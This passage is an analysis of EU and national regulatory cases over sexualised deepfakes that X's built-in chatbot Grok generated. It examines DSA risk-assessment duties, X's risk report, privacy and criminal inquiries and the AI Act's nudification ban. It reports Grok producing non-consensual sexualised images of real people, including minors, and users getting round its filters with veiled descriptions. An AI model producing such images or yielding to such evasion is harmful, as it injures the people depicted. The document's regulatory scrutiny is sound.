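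The Board's other powers are of little use against Grok. At the request of at least three Coordinators, the Board can ask a platform's home regulator to look into a suspected breach, but not once the Commission is investigating the same breach. The Commission also needs the Board's recommendation before it can impose special crisis measures on very large platforms. The law limits those measures to serious threats to public security or public health, and Grok's images would be hard to describe that way.

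### Authorities acting under other laws

The Commission's case displaced only those national powers that came from the DSA. *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a separate body from Coimisiún na Meán, opened what it called a "large-scale inquiry" into Grok. The inquiry covers how personal data was handled and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images, including of minors, according to Kiprinform's *Global regulators act against sexually explicit Grok content on X*.

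The inquiry falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which treats a recognisable photograph of someone as personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for the whole EU under the GDPR because X is based in Dublin, and it can itself order changes and impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. By contrast, Coimisiún na Meán, also an Irish regulator, assists the European Commission under the DSA.

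Under the GDPR, other countries' privacy regulators can object to the Irish authority's draft decision. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding ruling. The European Board for Digital Services cannot issue rulings that bind the Commission. Slovenia's privacy regulator may therefore have more say over the GDPR decision on Grok than AKOS, the country's Digital Services Coordinator, will have over the DSA decision.

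Data protection authorities also issued a joint statement in February, on AI-generated imagery and privacy. A newsletter carried by the Polish site piotrkow.pl described it as the position of 61 authorities from around the world, prepared through the enforcement working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, their international network. Like the Board's statement, it was not binding on companies, but many of the authorities behind it can investigate and fine under their own laws.

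Criminal prosecutors can pursue individuals as well as companies. Spain's government ordered prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over the alleged spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Kiprinform reports. The Paris prosecutor's office, which was already investigating X, extended its inquiry to Grok's sexual deepfakes. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, the day before the Board met in support of the Commission's case.

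The French inquiry may also examine whether anyone at X wanted the controversy, a question the Coordinators have not publicly raised. Vergnolle links to a *Le Monde* report of 21 March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging it to inflate X's value. The surge that followed Musk's bikini picture does not prove a motive. Proof of one could also help the Commission show the intent or negligence that a fine requires.

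## Did X assess and reduce the risk?

The Commission's case over Grok rests on Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Under Article 34, X must identify and assess its systemic risks every year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires X to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, and Article 42 requires it to send the Commission the results of its assessments.

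| Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Was Grok part of X's service, or a system related to it? | Contracts and data flows between X and xAI, and records of who could change or switch off Grok's image functions on X |
| Did X identify and assess the risk from Grok? (Article 34) | The unredacted risk assessments and their supporting documents, which X must keep for at least three years |
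| Did X assess the new functions before launch and report to the Commission? (Articles 34 and 42) | A dated assessment for each launch, and the Commission's own record of what it received |
| Were the safeguards reasonable, proportionate and effective? (Article 35) | Test results from before launch, logs of the requests Grok refused and fulfilled, and fresh tests after each change |

Failing to assess a risk and failing to reduce it are separate breaches. A platform could describe a danger accurately and do nothing about it, or block harmful images well without writing an assessment. The European Commission treats the two separately in its December 2026 findings on Meta. It faults Meta's assessment for overlooking tactics such as advertisements with AI-generated likenesses of public figures, and Meta's safeguards for failing to detect the fake accounts behind scam advertisements.

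Neither breach depends on who is liable for a particular picture, and one illegal image would not by itself prove that X's safeguards were unreasonable. A criminal court would instead ask who made the image, what they knew and what national law forbids. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines when AI companies are criminally liable for child abuse images that their users generate, and in several situations treats the company's awareness of the material as a key factor.

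### Whether Grok counts as part of X

The DSA does not define a "related system", but Yaşar (2026) argues in *Digital Services Act as AI governance* that the term is wide enough to include Grok. Under the law's preamble, platforms should consider all the algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk, and a chatbot is clearly one of those. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also places AI models embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's risk rules. Grok seems to be embedded in X. Users reach it through a tab on X or by tagging its account, and when xAI bought X in March 2025, Musk announced that the companies would combine their data, models and staff.

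Yaşar also sees room for doubt. Lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly with users' content in mind, and the AI Act has its own risk rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. These doubts probably affect how deeply the Commission can intervene more than whether @Grok falls under the DSA. Yaşar reasons that if Grok is a related system, X may have to build safeguards into the chatbot and its underlying model as well as the platform.

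Vergnolle uses corporate law to argue for including Grok's variants. This argument is weakest for the standalone app and website, which people can use without opening X. But the "Edit Image" button sent users from X to that website, so it would be hard to exclude edits that began with a picture on X, even on a narrow reading of the law. The Commission has avoided part of the problem by investigating Grok's functions "in the X service". Vergnolle wants it to go further and rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments at will.

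### What X wrote about its risks

X's third annual risk report (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. Grok gained its first image functions on X during that period, but X never names Grok in the report, as Vergnolle and AI Forensics both point out. The published version is redacted, so the Commission may have seen more than the public.

X recognised generative AI as a danger. It wrote that new models had made illegal AI-generated content more likely, and that such content "may then be disseminated on our Platform". This wording describes images made elsewhere and then posted on X, and several of X's safeguards rest on the same assumption. X compares uploads with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It had also recently connected its systems to StopNCII.org, a service that circulates hashes of victims' intimate images. Hash matching only finds copies of known images,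 so it cannot detect a new one made by Grok. X lists other scanning tools, but their descriptions are too heavily redacted to show whether they could detect new images.

X's method starts with the inherent risk, meaning the danger before any safeguards, which it derives from probability and severity. It then combines that with a score for the strength of its controls to reach the residual risk. For the two risks closest to the Grok case, it reached these ratings:

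| | Spread of CSAM | Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Likely to almost certain | Likely |
| Severity | High | High |
| Inherent risk | High | High |
| Strength of controls | "Managed" | "Defined", a weaker grade |
| Residual risk | Low | Medium |

The low rating for CSAM therefore depends on X's confidence in its own controls. X also used the share of user reports about CSAM to estimate how widely the material spreads, and admits that this measure is imperfect. It added that no particular incident had changed the risk over the year. That may have been true in June 2025, but Article 34 also covers harm that has not yet happened, and by then anyone could ask @Grok to alter a photograph.

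Vergnolle criticises X's reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, even though a child who doesn't use X can still appear in an altered photograph.

X's admission about adults may damage it more. It gave its controls on gender-based violence the weaker grade because "there is no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity. In describing the further measures it planned for that group of risks, X mentioned self-harm and suicide but not intimate images. Four months after the report, the "Edit Image" button appeared across the platform. X will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

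The report concludes overall that controls reduce most risks to a low or medium level, in the same words as X's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2024* (2024). Repeating a conclusion is not a breach, but the Commission criticised Meta for failing to learn from a risk that stayed largely the same over four annual reports.

### The assessment due before launch

X wrote that all its products go through safety checks before deployment. It also said it had "incorporated and followed" a process for identifying functions likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. If that process worked as X described, X should have a record for every major Grok launch, containing either a risk assessment or its reasons for not making one. Investigators can ask for these records.

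The 2025 annual report describes X's services as they were around 30 June, before Grok Imagine or the "Edit Image" button launched, so it cannot serve as an assessment of either.

X's best defence is probably that no single launch was "likely" to have a "critical" impact, since the DSA does not define that threshold. The argument is more plausible for @Grok's first image functions, in March 2025, than for the button in December. By then, xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website, in August, and the Commission had sent X questions about Grok, in September. According to AI Forensics, users were also increasingly asking @Grok to undress people. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If the two states can prove it,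 X will find it harder to call the images an unforeseen misuse.

heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states outright that X made no risk assessment before integrating Grok. The European Commission did not go that far when it opened the case, though this should be the easiest of the suspected breaches to prove, because the Commission knows what it received.

### Whether the safeguards worked

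Grok's safeguards were weak before the surge. The main evidence is that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualised images. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users, but a small team does not prove that the filters were bad.

X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it restricted image generation by @Grok to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make images, and payment details may have made abusers easier to trace. But the restriction did not change what Grok would make for subscribers.

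On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

That last condition fits badly with Article 35. Member states' laws on these images differ, and a 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives governments until June 2027 to criminalise publishing fabricated sexually explicit images. A block that follows local law would protect a woman in one member state but not in another. X's duty to reduce the risk of gender-based violence also covers harm that is not a crime.

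The sharp fall that AI Forensics measured in the share of revealing images was a real improvement. It began before X announced the second set of restrictions, so X had presumably already tightened its filters, though the limit to subscribers had also changed who was requesting images. The speed of the fall also counts against X, because if it could cut the share this far within two weeks, it could probably have done much the same before launch.

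Later checks found gaps in the new restrictions. On 20 January Grok could still sexualise pictures of people, and in June the magazine WIRED found that people were still using Grok Imagine to make sexualised images and videos of famous women, including the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which summarises the investigation, says that users got round the limits with veiled descriptions and that some of the material spread on X. Some was removed after WIRED asked about it. The same article says that Canada's privacy regulator had not yet seen evidence that the restrictions worked.

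WIRED's examples show that people could defeat the safeguards, but not how often they did. The examples also concern a tool that people can use outside X, so the Commission would have to establish which images came from functions on the platform.

PCWPlus.hu's *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* reports that in September the *New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection still found child abuse material on X, although X had by then restricted Grok more tightly. This finding bears more on X's rating of CSAM than on Grok.

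In January X admitted to "lapses in safeguards" at xAI, but it can fairly say that Article 35 does not require perfection. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that users can also get round the blocks OpenAI and Google place on requests for nude images of people. But a filter that takes effort to evade is very different from one that lets through a plain request.

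The Commission considered that wider concerns remained and opened its case twelve days after the 14 January announcement. Improvements to the filters in January were not evidence that X had assessed the risk before December.

### Whether the case is arbitrary

Marieke Ehlers and Sebastian Kruis, two Dutch members of the European Parliament, object that acting against X is arbitrary because people manipulated images long before Grok existed. They are right about the history. Nudification apps had been spreading for years before the scandal, as Köver points out, and people could fake a nude photograph with ordinary editing software long before that.

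The Commission's case, however, concerns how X deployed Grok's functions on its own platform and whether it assessed and reduced the risks of doing so, not image manipulation in general. Faking a convincing picture by hand takes skill and time, and the person who makes it still has to find an audience. @Grok could produce one from a single sentence and posted the result under the victim's own photograph. By the main estimates, it produced millions of such images within days. A platform that makes an old kind of abuse free and instant can turn it into a systemic risk. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) makes the more general point that systemic risks often come from a platform's design and business model, not solely from how users behave.

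To show that the Commission acted arbitrarily, the two members would need an example of another very large platform whose built-in chatbot published such images on a similar scale but which the Commission did not investigate. The Commission has opened cases over risk management against Meta and TikTok, so it has not enforced these duties only against X.

The DSA treats companies unequally, because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest platforms. A small website that exists only to undress people in photographs has no duty to assess systemic risks. The EU has tried to deal with such sites through the AI Act.

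### The AI Act's ban on nudification tools

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording.

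A company may not put a system on the EU market if making such material is its intended purpose. That catches dedicated nudification apps. The ban also catches a general chatbot if two conditions hold together:

- Its design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the company observes or others report.

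In early January, Grok would probably have met both conditions if its output included nudity or explicit acts. But the ban cannot apply to those events because it took effect eleven months later.

The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so the ban would not cover most of the X users who typed the requests, and they would have to be dealt with under criminal law.

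Unlike the DSA, the ban applies to xAI as the supplier of the AI system, so it covers the standalone Grok app, and nobody has to decide whether Grok is "related" to X. Under the ban, an authority also doesn't need to examine how X assessed its risks, only whether the system has adequate safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office coordinates the authorities' work.

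In another respect, the ban is narrower than the DSA. Much of what Grok posted in January showed people in bikinis or underwear, and such pictures may not show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The Commission can still consider those images under the DSA, where X's duties extend to gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. AI Forensics warned in January that laws focused on sexually explicit content miss other abuse, such as using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

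The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the member states' governments and the Parliament added it while negotiating a package meant to simplify the AI Act. In comments released by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a ban, while Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the package and make the law less predictable. The digital-rights network EDRi accepted that the harm was real, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) called the new prohibitions rushed and said lawmakers should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

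Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead the Parliament's work on the package, argued that the ban stops the abuse "at source", whereas victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones.

Vergnolle has the better argument about Grok on X. X has had to assess and reduce its systemic risks since 2023, so regulators didn't need the new ban to ask whether it had. McNamara's argument is stronger for the standalone app and for small nudification sites, where regulators could do much less under the DSA.

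The new ban depends just as much on enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.
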